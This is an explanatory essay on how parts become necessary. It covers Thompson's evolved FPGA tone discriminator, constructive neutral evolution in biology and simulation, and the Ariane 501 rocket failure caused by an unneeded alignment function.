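Unlike Nordin and Banzhaf's single-instruction test, the search can't rule out both of two parts that do the same job, because the clamps stay in place. Both methods can still keep two parts that cancel each other out, so the search may overestimate the number of cells that matter.

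The search also had trouble with some cells in the top-left corner of the array. Clamping any one of them reduced fitness by less than the measurement noise, so the program accepted every clamp. By the time it had clamped them all, the circuit was noticeably worse. As a hypothetical example, suppose the test can detect only losses of 0.5 per cent or more, and each of six cells contributes 0.2 per cent. If the program compares each trial with the one before, it will accept all six clamps and lose 1.2 per cent without detecting any loss. If it compares each trial with the intact circuit, it will reject the third clamp, and which cell that is will depend on the order in which it tried them. Thompson finished this part by hand, using several runs of the automatic search as a guide. After each new clamp, he watched the oscilloscope for minutes, looking for occasional spikes.

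Thirty-two cells were left. Thompson had already traced the wires and found that some of these cells, shaded grey in his diagram, had no connected path to the output. Yet clamping them made the circuit worse. He suggested that they acted on their immediate neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

Some grey cells mattered more than others. Clamping one in the top-left corner had a small effect, either adding unwanted pulses to the output or slightly delaying its response to a change of tone. Clamping the one at the bottom right severely degraded the circuit. No neighbour used this cell's computed result, but two working connections ran through it, so it was less isolated than "unconnected" suggests.

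The other 68 cells appeared inert, but the test used only two tones, so it would have missed a cell that mattered only for a 3 kHz tone. Thompson thought the working core might be small because this kind of search can favour circuits that most mutations leave unharmed. The same protection argument appears in genetic programming, where programs can grow. The grid is fixed at 100 cells, so a circuit gains protection by using fewer of them.

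### The 1999 analysis

Thompson and Paul Layzell returned to the circuit in 1999 to find out whether an engineer could trust such a circuit without being able to say what each part did. Their methods resembled those of neuroscience more than ordinary circuit design. They fed the circuit abnormal inputs, measured its power consumption, routed internal signals off the chip, simulated it, rebuilt it from separate chips, and examined its evolutionary ancestors.

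Thompson and Layzell began by redrawing the circuit as if every cell were an ordinary logic gate. This assumption was doubtful in general, but it proved accurate for the half of each cycle when the incoming wave was high. In many of the gates, one input could determine the output regardless of the others, as a 0 does in an AND gate. While the wave was high, a cascade of these gates cut all the feedback loops in two of the circuit's three parts, labelled A and B, and both parts stopped changing within 20 nanoseconds. The effect was the same as multiplying a branch by zero, except that the tone turned it on and off. The remaining part, C, fed its own output back to itself and so held the circuit's output steady.

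In tests with single high pulses, the output went to 5 volts after a short pulse and returned to 0 after a long one. It always settled within 200 nanoseconds after the pulse ended. The pulses that correspond to the two tones last 50 and 500 microseconds, so even the shorter one lasts 2,500 times as long as A and B take to go still. The circuit therefore responded to the length of the pulse even though nothing in it appeared to be happening for almost all of that time.

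Thompson and Layzell tried hard to find hidden activity. Power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They brought internal signals out to a pin one at a time, which sometimes altered or destroyed the circuit's behaviour, but they still observed at least one signal from every feedback loop while the circuit was working, and none changed during a pulse. They also designed a detector from two spare cells to check for very brief circulating signals, and it found none. Neither the simulation nor the copy built from separate chips could do the task at all.

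The earliest ancestor that responded to frequency provided a better clue. It kept its output low during a pulse, then oscillated at one of two speeds depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower speed. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams, and the mutations between them changed only details such as the source of an input that a cell's function didn't use. The circuit's ability to distinguish the tones began with these mutations, even though a programmer would call them edits to dead code, meaning code that never runs or whose result is never used.

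In the final circuit, part A does something similar. When the pulse ends, A starts to oscillate, and the first 100 nanoseconds of the oscillation depend on the pulse's length. Parts B and C turn this difference into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell understood this step well enough to reproduce it in simulation. The step depends critically on how long signals take to travel from A to B and C, and every grey cell is on or next to the path of those signals. When Thompson and Layzell varied the delays in the simulation, they got much the same faults as when they interfered with the grey cells on the chip. They concluded that the grey cells fine-tune the delays, but didn't establish through which physical coupling.

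Thompson and Layzell could not identify the cause of the initial difference in A. Something in the chip changes slowly during the pulse and leaves A in a different starting state. They ruled out continuing circuit activity, heat produced by the circuit itself, and metastability, in which a gate's output lingers between 0 and 1. They guessed that a stray capacitance somewhere in the chip slowly charges or discharges.

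Even simple electronic systems can behave normally for a long time and then abruptly change to another mode, which a five-second fitness test would miss. Thompson and Layzell judged this kind of long-term misbehaviour highly unlikely in the evolved circuit, because the incoming wave forces the whole circuit into a stable logical state every time it goes high. With a 1 kHz tone, an abnormal oscillation can last at most half a millisecond before the next reset. In the rule for removing components, this argument lowers *q*, the chance that keeping the circuit causes an accident, without a full account of how the circuit works. It doesn't cover ageing or temperature changes, which could alter the unidentified effect itself.

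### How the popular story differs

The circuit became famous through retellings that leave out this analysis. One of them, Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007), describes five cells with no path to the output and says that disabling any one of them made the chip lose its ability to tell the tones apart. It adds that nobody had "the foggiest notion how it worked" and says the cells' influence was most likely magnetic.

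By 2007, the explanation of those cells was eight years old. Thompson's own tests contradict the claim that each was indispensable, since clamping the ones in the top-left corner caused only stray pulses or small delays. Damn Interesting gives the number of working cells as 37, against Thompson's 32, so someone may have counted the five unconnected cells twice. The larger mistake is to treat the unconnected cells as the mystery. Thompson and Layzell could say what those cells contributed, but they could not explain the slow timing effect that starts the process. That effect acts on part A, whose wiring they had mapped.

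The retelling is right that the circuit was unreliable on other chips of the same model. Thompson and Layzell found that it performed worse on a nominally identical FPGA.

### Heat, cold and a different patch of silicon

The circuit has no clock, so its timing depends entirely on the physical behaviour of its components, which varies with temperature. During evolution, the chip's case stayed within about 5°C of 31.2°C. At 31.2°C, the final circuit output a steady 5 volts for any tone above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for any below 1.6 kHz, which left a good margin around both test tones. Thompson then heated the chip to 43.0°C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. Both changes shifted the frequencies at which the output switched, and the output briefly dropped to 0 volts during the 10 kHz tone when the chip was hot and briefly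 jumped to 5 volts during the 1 kHz tone when it was cold. The circuit worked perfectly across the 10-degree range in which it had evolved, which Thompson thought was all anyone could reasonably expect.

Thompson also loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7 per cent of its fitness, but another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of perfect fitness, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Those 100 generations amount to about seven hours of testing at five seconds per circuit, whereas the original run needed some 4,100 generations to get rid of the last spikes. When Thompson moved the new population back to the old region, the leading circuit again got worse, but another one worked perfectly. The runners-up, which looked redundant while the circuit stayed in place, were therefore useful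 once it moved. If he had saved only the winner, he would have had to restart from the degraded circuit.

As a remedy, Thompson planned to score each candidate circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit relying on the peculiarities of one chip would score badly. He did not promise that this would work, because no test could include every combination of conditions.

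*Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), from an independent group at Bell Labs, reports the same problem in circuits evolved on FPGAs to switch on and off at a chosen frequency. Their frequencies depended on temperature and on the particular piece of silicon. The circuits also satisfied the fitness measure by running at a multiple of the target frequency, because the measure did not distinguish multiples from the target.

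### Repeating the experiment on newer chips

Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series soon after Thompson's experiments. Its successors had secret configuration formats, so researchers could no longer set individual configuration bits. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, revived the method on the Lattice iCE40, a cheap chip whose format outsiders had reverse-engineered. They evolved one circuit that made its output voltage swing as widely as possible and another that produced pulses at a target frequency, a task Thompson had also worked on.

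The pulse circuit's output unexpectedly stayed high and dipped at irregular intervals, and the evaluator counted each return from a dip as a pulse. The count could miss the target by up to 100 per second. The circuit produced no output on two other chips of the same model, and on another it ran at about 30 kHz with a different waveform. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output fell to 0 volts. Normal behaviour returned once the chip had cooled. After refrigeration at 7°C, the circuit took several minutes to start, by which time the chip was nearly back to its usual temperature.

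Whitley and colleagues also measured how much the chips differed by running a simple hand-made oscillator on four of them. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of about 6 per cent. A clocked digital design can hide such differences, but they affect an unclocked circuit, and evolution may come to depend on them. The results confirm Thompson's findings about temperature and individual chips, but not his central result, because the group was still working on the tone discriminator when the paper appeared.

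One obstacle was the time it takes to load a configuration. Thompson's run involved 50 circuits over 5,000 generations, or 250,000 loadings. At the 3.5 seconds per loading that Whitley and colleagues reported, loading alone would take ten days. In *Reduction of Bitstream Size for Low-Cost iCE40 FPGAs*, Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan (2022) cut loading time by up to 79 per cent by removing unnecessary data from the configuration files. They estimated that this saved more than 11 hours over 250,000 loadings on their own equipment, which was already much faster.

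*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports a replication of Thompson's experiment in which a tone discriminator evolved on an iCE40. The set-up could reconfigure the chip over 130 times as often as earlier approaches. The result shows that Thompson's task can also be solved on a different model of chip from his. *Evolution in Materio* describes a looser variant in which a physical material replaced the FPGA and had to distinguish 100 Hz from 5 kHz. Some attempts failed, but at least one produced a working discriminator.

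A second circuit can perform the same task in a different way. The Lattice chip has different wiring and transistors, so its discriminator might use another timing effect or might not depend on any unconnected cells. Finding out would require another clamping search, with tests long enough to detect losses as small as those found in the top-left corner of Thompson's circuit.

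## How a part becomes needed without improving anything

Thompson's clamping search found cells that his circuit needed, but such a search can't show how they came to be needed. Each part may have improved the system when it arrived, but biologists have also described a form of entrenchment in which a part does nothing useful at first and becomes needed only because something else breaks.

### A wrapper that corrects bad input

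An invented example from software shows the steps. A shop's program has ten sections, its callers, that store prices through one function. That function accepts a price in pence as plain digits, such as "1250", and fails if it meets a comma. A programmer puts a *wrapper*, a small function that passes data on to another, between the callers and the original:

```python
def save_price(text):
    store_price(text.replace(",", ""))
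```

1. *A redundant part appears.* Every caller already sends plain digits, so the wrapper finds no commas to remove. Deleting it would change nothing.
2. *The part masks a fault elsewhere.* Someone rewrites one caller using a library that prints the price as "1,250". Without the wrapper, a test would fail and the programmer would fix the caller. With it, the right price reaches the database and every test passes.
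3. *The fault spreads because it is harmless.* Other programmers copy the faulty caller or adopt the same library.
4. *The part can no longer go.* Deleting the wrapper would now break every caller that sends commas.

The program stored the correct prices before the first step and still does after the last. An ablation at the end would show that the program needs the wrapper, but the program can't do anything now that it couldn't do before the wrapper was added.

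The callers could all return to plain digits by chance, but the odds are poor. Suppose that each month a clean caller has a 5 per cent chance of turning faulty, and a faulty one has a 1 per cent chance that someone happens to clean it up. After the first caller turns faulty, nine others can still do so and only one can turn back. A second fault is therefore about 9 × 5 = 45 times as likely as a return to none. In general, if faults arise *r* times as readily as they disappear, and *n* callers can have one,

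```
odds of a second fault against a return to none = r × (n − 1)
long-run chance of no faults at all = 1 / (r + 1)ⁿ
```

With *r* = 5 and *n* = 10, the long-run chance that all ten callers are clean is about one in 60 million. Programmers can find the callers and fix them all together instead of waiting for chance. But they first have to discover that the wrapper is correcting something, and this wrapper doesn't record its corrections.

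### Neutral changes that add up

Both formulas come from Arlin Stoltzfus's *On the possibility of constructive neutral evolution* (1999), which gave the process its name. "Constructive" means that more parts come to contribute to an organism's survival and reproduction. "Neutral" means that chance, rather than natural selection, determines whether each change spreads. This happens when a change's effect on reproduction is much smaller than one divided by the effective population size, roughly the number of breeding individuals. In a population of 10,000, a mutation that reduces the number of offspring by one in a million spreads or disappears almost entirely by chance.

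The wrapper's ability to remove commas existed before anything needed it. Stoltzfus called such an ability an *excess capacity*. *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* (Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues, 2021) explains that Michael Gray and colleagues later used *pre-suppression* to mean the masking of a fault by a remedy that was already there. Gray's group called the result "irremediable complexity".

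One of Stoltzfus's main examples comes from trypanosomes, a group of single-celled parasites. Cells make an RNA copy of a gene and build a protein from the copy. In a trypanosome's mitochondria, the copies of some genes are unusable until the cell inserts the RNA letter U at exact positions, thousands in all. Short pieces of RNA called guide RNAs mark the positions. The proteins built from the edited copies are ordinary.

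Stoltzfus argued that the guides existed before the genes decayed, and so did not evolve to repair the damage. A guide begins as a copy of a stretch of the gene. If the gene had already lost a letter, the guide would lack it too and couldn't direct the repair. With the guide already present, the gene could lose a letter without harm, but after that the cell could no longer do without the guide.

A single guide can cover one or two dozen positions, so the cell has many more ways to become more dependent on it than less. Mutations also delete single letters more often than they insert them. With 12 positions and four deletions for every insertion, the second formula gives a long-run chance of about one in 244 million that the gene needs no editing.

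A redundant part can also disappear before anything depends on it. According to *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology*, two parts with overlapping activities decay until either one activity is gone or the organism needs both. Stoltzfus used these two possible outcomes to explain why fish keep so many duplicate genes. An ancestor of salmon probably doubled its whole genome 50 to 100 million years ago, and about half of the duplicates examined still survive. Earlier neutral models, which allowed only mutations that destroy a gene outright, predicted that almost every duplicate would vanish within a few million years.

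Stoltzfus added mutations that weaken a gene without disabling it. If each of two copies falls to 60 per cent of the activity the fish needs, the fish must keep both. In simulations that he and a colleague had not yet published, this kind of decay preserved roughly 10 to 30 per cent of the pairs. That would account for many of the surviving duplicates, but not all of them in salmon, which have kept half of their pairs.

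*The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour* (2025) extends the theory to animal behaviour and gives two further reasons why dependence tends to grow. Systems generally tolerate an added component better than a missing one, and a new dependency can mask further faults. The wrapper could come to mask another fault if a programmer saw that it already handled commas and made it handle currency signs too.

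### Rebuilding an ancient protein ring

The order of events in the argument about guide RNAs is based on logic. In *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine*, Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues (2012) rebuilt ancient parts of the V-ATPase, a pump that makes compartments inside cells acidic by moving protons across a membrane. In animals and most other organisms with complex cells, the pump contains a ring made of two kinds of protein, Vma3 and Vma16. Fungi have a third kind, Vma11, and their pump fails if any of the three is missing. Researchers have since revised the number of proteins in the ring, but not the number of kinds.

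Finnigan and colleagues compared the sequences of 139 present-day ring proteins, worked out their family tree, and calculated the most probable sequences of the ancestors. The tree showed that Vma3 and Vma11 descend from one protein whose gene was duplicated, probably about 800 million to a billion years ago. They then had genes made for the ancestral proteins and put them into yeast that lacked some of its own ring protein genes. They mainly tested whether the yeast could grow in a high concentration of calcium chloride, which it can't do without a working pump.

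| Rebuilt protein | Can replace Vma3 | Can replace Vma11 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared ancestor, before the duplication | Yes | Yes |
| Early Vma3, after the duplication | Yes | No |
| Early Vma11, after the duplication | No | Yes |

The shared ancestor, together with the rebuilt ancestor of Vma16, restored growth in yeast that lacked all three of its own ring proteins. Two kinds of protein therefore once did the work that fungi now need three to do.

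Finnigan and colleagues attached each rebuilt protein to one side or the other of Vma16 to fix its place in the ring. The shared ancestor worked on either side, but early Vma3 worked only on the clockwise side and early Vma11 only on the anticlockwise side. A ring that closes around Vma16 therefore needs both.

Right after the duplication, both copies could fill every place, so either could lose one of its abilities without harm. Once they had lost different abilities, the cell needed both. Removing Vma11 from modern yeast stops the pump, but that result alone would be misleading, because the group found nothing that Vma11 had added.

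The early Vma3 lineage had accumulated 25 amino acid changes and the early Vma11 lineage had accumulated 31, but one from each was enough to recreate the need for a third kind of protein. Finnigan and colleagues took the changes that modern fungi still share and put them into the shared ancestor one at a time. V15F, at position 15, removed the ancestor's ability to replace Vma3. M22I, at position 22, greatly reduced its ability to replace Vma11, but some remained, so other mutations probably contributed. Joseph Thornton, one of the study's leaders, told the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) that such complexes arose partly by "breaking rather than gaining new functions".

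Finnigan and colleagues knew of no comparable study of another molecular machine, so they couldn't say how common the process was. *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* later identified at least eight other duplications that resemble the split between Vma3 and Vma11. This recurrence makes it less likely that the split was a one-off accident, but doesn't show whether it was neutral, because selection could also have favoured the same split repeatedly.

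Proteins can become dependent on one another without duplication. The Max Planck Institute for Terrestrial Microbiology's *Molecular time travel* (2020) describes work, also involving Thornton, on why proteins remain in complexes that may bring no benefit. When two proteins stick together, the surfaces between them are shielded from water, so mutations can make those surfaces water-repellent without doing harm. If the proteins later separated, the exposed surfaces could make them unstable or cause them to clump, so selection keeps them together even if joining never helped the cell.

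### Could the third protein have been an improvement?

Finnigan and colleagues measured growth in one demanding medium and the acidity of one compartment, so they could have missed a benefit that appears only in heat or starvation. They could also have missed a very small benefit. In a population of ten million, selection can favour an advantage of one part in 100,000, which is a hundred times the neutral threshold but far too small to notice by comparing patches of yeast on a laboratory plate.

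The group's own results also contain a hint of improvement. V15F destroyed the shared ancestor's ability to replace Vma3 but made the ancestor better at replacing Vma11. Early Vma3 and early Vma11 each supported more growth in its own role than the shared ancestor did. Finnigan and colleagues accepted that specialization might have raised fitness. The comparison may be unfair to the ancestor, though, because it had to fit together with modern yeast proteins in these tests, and the later proteins were more closely related to the ones they replaced.

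Even a perfect test today would leave the origin uncertain. The duplication might have helped at first, perhaps by supplying more protein in conditions that no longer exist, and become neutral later. A part can also arise neutrally and acquire a use afterwards. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues suggest that selection has probably refined the trypanosomes' editing machinery since it first became necessary.

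Defenders of the neutral account can reply that mutations that damage a protein's contacts are far more common than mutations that create a new function. Finnigan and colleagues showed that damage alone could produce the three-part ring, and earlier genetic screens of yeast found no sign that Vma11 had gained a new role. Anyone proposing an adaptive explanation therefore has to identify a benefit that the neutral account doesn't need. This evidence makes the neutral history plausible but doesn't prove it.

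The same method can also detect a benefit. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues cite a reconstruction of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in vertebrate blood. The first step, in which single proteins joined into pairs, may have been neutral. When the pairs joined into groups of four, the protein immediately gained useful properties, including cooperativity, in which binding one oxygen molecule makes it easier to bind the next.

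Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues still consider most proposed cases of constructive neutral evolution speculative, and note that the theory is stated mostly in words and needs a mathematical treatment. Stoltzfus (2012) argued in *Constructive neutral evolution* that the possibility of such a process matters even if it is uncommon, because biologists had treated selection as the only source of direction in evolution.

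### Complexity that selection does not undo

Hidden benefits are less of a problem in a simulation, because the computer calculates every organism's fitness. *The complexity ratchet* (Liard, Parsons and colleagues, 2020) used a program called Aevol to test whether complexity would evolve when a simple organism could do everything required.

An organism in Aevol has a genome written in 0s and 1s. The program translates each gene into a protein, which it represents as a triangle with a position, a height and a width. It adds the triangles together and compares the resulting shape with a target. A closer match gives higher fitness, up to a maximum of 1. Aevol's usual targets are smooth curves, which triangles can only approximate. Liard and colleagues used a single triangle as the target, so one well-tuned gene could match it perfectly.

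They ran 300 populations of 1,024 organisms for 270,000 generations, 100 at each of three mutation rates. They counted an organism as simple if all its working proteins had the same position and width, since such triangles add up to one triangle, and as complex otherwise. 229 of the 300 lineages were complex by generation 250,000, although complex organisms had an average fitness of only 0.42, with a wide spread, compared with 0.99 for simple ones.

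The geometry of the triangles explains how this can happen. In an invented example, the target is a triangle centred at 0.5, with a height of 0.5 and a base from 0.4 to 0.6. The first protein is a triangle centred at 0.45, with half the target's height and half its width. It lies inside the target and covers a quarter of the target's area. The uncovered part is a lopsided triangle, which no single protein can fill because Aevol's proteins are all symmetrical. A second protein, centred at 0.5 with the target's full height but half its width, covers another half of the target's area.

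Now suppose a mutation adds the ideal protein, the one that matches the whole target by itself:

| Proteins already present | Mismatch before, as a share of the target's area | Mismatch after adding the ideal protein |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| First | 75% | 25% |
| First and second | 25% | 75% |

Adding the ideal protein helps an organism that has only the first protein, but harms one that already has the first two, because the combined shape then overshoots the target. Deleting either of those two is also harmful. The easiest improvement is to add a third small protein that fills the remaining gap. In this example, three proteins would match the target perfectly, but the proteins that actually evolved fitted together less neatly, and each new one tended to leave a more awkward shape for the next to fill.

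Liard and colleagues call this a *ratchet*, and it differs from Stoltzfus's process because selection drives it. The added genes improved the organisms that acquired them, but led them away from a much better solution. An ablation would show that removing any of these genes makes the organism worse, which is a good reason to keep each one. It wouldn't show that starting over with one gene could more than double the average fitness.

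Liard and colleagues looked for indirect advantages that might have compensated for the complex organisms' lower fitness. Complex organisms were less likely than simple ones to produce offspring with unchanged fitness, and they weren't consistently more likely to produce fitter offspring. The group then took a typical organism of each type and let its descendants evolve without selection. Within 10,000 generations, complexity had fallen almost to nothing, because random mutations destroyed the signals that mark where genes begin. Drift alone therefore couldn't explain the complex organisms.

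Whether a lineage would become simple or complex was usually set early, often before generation 1,000. Of the 236 lineages that were complex at generation 10,000, only eight had become simple by generation 250,000. Gene duplication seems to have been important in starting the ratchet. When Liard and colleagues blocked duplications and other large rearrangements but kept the total number of mutations about the same, 98 of 100 populations evolved simple organisms, compared with 25 of 100 in the original experiment.

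The numbers depend on the model. Liard and colleagues expect that simple organisms would win more often in much larger populations, where fitter competitors have more chances to appear before the ratchet starts. Aevol also leaves out ecosystems and networks of genes that regulate one another. The simulations are strong evidence that selection can build and preserve unnecessary complexity, but they don't show how often this happens in nature.

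When Liard and colleagues continued the runs for another 100,000 generations at higher mutation rates, the ratchet sometimes reversed. In 156 of the 463 trials that began with complex organisms, the organisms became simple, and their fitness rose by an average of 0.69. Of these reversals, 144 occurred at the highest rate, one mutation of each type per thousand letters of genome per generation. At that rate, a long genome rarely reaches the next generation intact, so lineages lost genes even when each loss reduced their fitness. They could reach the single-triangle solution, which had been available from the start, only after losing enough genes.

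## Ariane 501: a function kept from the previous rocket

A part can also lose its purpose because the system around it changes. The European rocket Ariane 5 inherited navigation software from its predecessor, Ariane 4, including a function it didn't need. On 4 June 1996, about 30 seconds into Ariane 5's first flight (flight 501), an error in that function shut down both navigation units, and the rocket broke up. Lions (1996), who chaired the official Inquiry Board, set out its findings in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*.

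Engineers still knew why they had written the function and what it did on Ariane 4, so it wasn't a mystery in the way that Thompson's unconnected cells were. It was opaque only on the new rocket, where nobody had worked out what it might do in flight. It also ran on every launch, unlike the disused code that started up again at the trading firm Knight Capital.

### What the function was for

An *inertial reference system* (SRI in the Board's abbreviation) measures a rocket's attitude and motion. Its gyros sense rotation, its accelerometers sense changes in velocity, and its internal computer turns these signals into angles and speeds. The rocket's main computer uses the results to steer the engine nozzles.

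The SRI tracks changes in orientation, so it needs a known starting orientation, which *alignment* provides while the rocket stands on the pad. The software finds the vertical from gravity and north from the Earth's rotation, a process that took 45 minutes or more on the earlier rockets. The method assumes that the rocket isn't moving, so after lift-off the software treats real movement as sensor error and its results are meaningless.

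On Ariane 4, the SRI entered flight mode nine seconds before the end of the countdown. Alignment could have stopped there, but the launch team might still have to halt the count. If they halted it within the next four seconds, before the rocket began other steps that took hours to reset, they could restart quickly enough to use a short launch window. This only worked if they didn't have to align the SRI again. The engineers therefore let alignment run for 50 seconds after flight mode began, the time the ground equipment needed to take back full control. The feature proved useful once, on Flight 33 in 1989.

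In an ordinary launch, nobody halted the count, and alignment ran on through about 40 seconds of flight. The Board doubted that this made sense even on Ariane 4. The ability to restart the count was usually dormant, because it was needed only in the rare launch where the count was halted. The 40 seconds of alignment in flight were useless on either rocket, because a countdown can't be halted after liftoff.

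Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the restart feature. Its developers kept the feature for "commonality", so that both rockets could use essentially the same software. The Board presumed that they had thought it "not wise to make changes in software which worked well on Ariane 4". This view has some merit because changing software can easily introduce new errors, as Nuseibeh (1997) pointed out in *Ariane 5*. However, he also reported that software maintenance researchers blamed the loss on the attitude "if it ain't broke, don't fix it".

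In the removal rule, *p* was close to zero because Ariane 5 didn't need the function. Keeping it risked an accident, although it seemed free because sharing software saves upkeep and the function had never caused one. Media reports put the loss of the rocket at $500 million. With *H* that large, even a one-in-1,000 chance of an accident costs $500,000 per flight on average. The developers would have had to weigh that figure against the cost of making and testing the change, which the rule leaves out.

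### From an overflow to a lost rocket

Alignment calculated a value called the *horizontal bias*, BH, which indicated how precise the alignment was. BH depended on the horizontal velocity that the SRI sensed. The software calculated it as a 64-bit floating-point number, which can hold very large values, and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer.

Sixteen bits have 65,536 possible patterns. A signed integer uses half of them for negative numbers, so it can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. The first bit shows the sign:

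```
0111 1111 1111 1111   =  32,767
1001 1100 0100 0000   = −25,536
```

The second pattern would represent 40,000 if all 16 bits were used for the number's size. In a signed 16-bit integer it represents −25,536, and 40,000 is too large to represent. When a number doesn't fit, some computers store the wrong number and continue, but the SRI's computer raised an *exception*, a signal that an operation has failed.

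BH stayed safely below the limit on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 accelerated faster and followed a different path, so its horizontal velocity built up five times as quickly. The Board didn't publish the values of BH, so the figures here are invented. Suppose BH rose steadily by 220 per second on Ariane 4. After 40 seconds it would be 8,800, and the limit of 32,767 is nearly four times that. On Ariane 5 it would rise by 1,100 per second and pass the limit after 29.8 seconds.

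The exception alone needn't have destroyed the rocket. The specification required the SRI to respond to any exception by reporting a failure, saving the details in memory and shutting down its processor. The SRI's developers were thinking of random hardware faults, which a second SRI was there to cover. If each unit had a one-in-1,000 chance of failing at random, both would fail in only about one flight in a million. But both units ran the same program and sensed the same motion, so an error in the program could shut them both down.

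| Seconds after the main engine's ignition command | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 | The SRIs enter flight mode, and the 50 seconds of alignment begin |
| About 7 | Lift-off |
| 36.7 | The conversion of BH fails in the backup SRI, which shuts down |
| About 0.05 later | The active SRI shuts down for the same reason |
| 39 | The rocket starts to break up |
| 47 | Alignment would have ended |

After failing, the active SRI sent the main computer a diagnostic pattern. The main computer treated the pattern as flight data and tried to correct a deviation that had never happened. Furniss reported in *Flight International* that the booster nozzles swung to their limit of 6 degrees while the rocket was travelling at about 860 km/h. The main engine's nozzle followed. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the force of the air tore the boosters from the main stage. Their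 separation triggered the self-destruct system, as its designers intended.

Searchers recovered both SRIs from the swamp and savanna near the launch pad. The data in their memories confirmed the sequence, and simulations with the real flight data reproduced it.

### Why BH had no protection

The SRI's developers had foreseen that a conversion might overflow. They checked every operation that could cause an exception and found seven variables at risk. Protecting a variable takes processor time, and they had set a maximum workload of 80 per cent for the SRI's computer, so they protected only four. They left the other three, including BH, unprotected because they believed that these were either physically limited or had a large safety margin.

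Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, defended this decision. They said that the analysis was correct for Ariane 4, and that engineers who have proved that something can't happen are entitled not to check for it. "Proved" is too strong, because the Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables, and concluded that the developers had not fully understood what values BH could take after lift-off. The developers' conclusion held for Ariane 4, but they hadn't established its limits.

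Nuseibeh thought the decision was right when the developers made it but wrong once the requirements changed, and he blamed the project for not reviewing it. A reviewer would have had trouble finding the reasoning. There was no explanation in the source code of why four conversions were protected and three were not, and the Board thought the volume of other documents had hidden the explanation from outsiders.

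The simplest protection would have been to store 32,767 whenever BH exceeded it. The stored value would have been wrong but probably harmless, since the flight didn't depend on alignment.

### Why the tests missed it

The project partners agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the SRI's specification, so nobody tested the SRI with the new countdown and flight path, although it went through environmental tests harsher than Ariane 5 required. Engineers could have run the missing test on the ground by turning the SRI on a turntable while feeding it artificial accelerometer signals. The Board concluded that such a test would have exposed the fault.

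The project had another opportunity in its simulations of complete flights. The original plan was to include the real SRIs and feed them artificial signals. In 1992, the project decided to use software models of them instead, for four reasons:

- it considered the SRIs fully qualified by their own tests;
- the artificial signals weren't precise enough to test the navigation software;
- engineers could simulate SRI failures only with a model;
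- the SRI worked in cycles of 1 millisecond and the simulator in cycles of 6, which made them hard to connect.

The Board accepted that these arguments were technically valid, but it would have given up some precision to test the real units. A model of the SRI's output could help test the main computer, but it couldn't reveal an error in the SRI's alignment code because it didn't contain that code.

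Keeping the alignment function, leaving BH unprotected and not testing with the new trajectory were separate decisions, and changing any one of them would probably have saved the flight. Protecting BH would have dealt with only one variable, while stopping alignment at lift-off would have prevented any fault in that function from causing an exception during flight. A realistic test could also have found faults in functions that the rocket did need. Ariane 4's good record could not replace such a test, because all its flights had taken place under conditions in which the alignment function was harmless.

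### Would a written contract have helped?

Jézéquel and Meyer thought that the real fault was reusing software without a precise specification. They recommended *design by contract*, in which each piece of code states what it requires from its callers and what it promises in return. In Eiffel, a programming language that Meyer designed, the conversion would begin like this:

```
convert (horizontal_bias: DOUBLE): INTEGER is
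  require
    horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias
```

The line under `require` is a *precondition*, which the input must satisfy. They said contracts would "probably" have prevented the crash. The computer could have checked the precondition during tests. More importantly, in their view, any competent quality team would have compared every precondition with how Ariane 5 used the code and seen the conflict at once. They conceded that the project would probably have turned the checks off in flight to save processor time.

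Ken Garlington, an engineer who had worked on flight-control software since 1984, disagreed in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (1997). He first pointed out that in the web version of Jézéquel and Meyer's example, the input was already an integer, so the overflow would have happened before the check. His other objection was that the precondition sets no lower limit, so it would accept −40,000, which also overflows. The printed version corrects only the first problem.

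Garlington's main objection was that the quality team's review depended on too many things going right. In an earlier draft, he listed five. Someone had to write the correct precondition. The reviewers had to have the right expertise, read the code rather than other documents, pick out this precondition from all the others, and have the Ariane 5 data they needed to check it. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance, the chance of all five would be only 33 per cent. The last was unlikely from the start, because the partners had deliberately left the trajectory out of the specification. If the supplier had tested the code with Ariane 4 data, the precondition would have been satisfied and the tests would not have revealed the problem.

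Checking the precondition in flight might not have helped. The SRI did detect the error, and then shut down as its specification required. A failed precondition would also have raised an exception, so the SRI would still have shut down unless someone had designed a better response.

Garlington also argued that contracts weren't necessary. The failure occurred in normal operation on the planned flight path, and a complete shutdown is hard to overlook, so a test of the integrated system would almost certainly have caught it. This also counts against the writer Tom DeMarco's claim, in a letter supporting Jézéquel and Meyer, that almost no other defence would have caught the problem.

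Some of the disagreement was about how much the original article had claimed. Dewar, an advocate of Ada, the language of the SRI software, supported clear interface requirements but found the argument for Eiffel "entirely unconvincing". Jézéquel replied that contracts were neither sufficient nor necessary, and that the essential step was to check a component's specification before using it in a new context. This claim is easier to defend than the article's "probably", and it is close to the Board's view. The Board wanted suppliers of critical equipment to declare any limits resulting from their design. It said that such a declaration would have exposed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory, although someone who knew the trajectory would still have had to read it.

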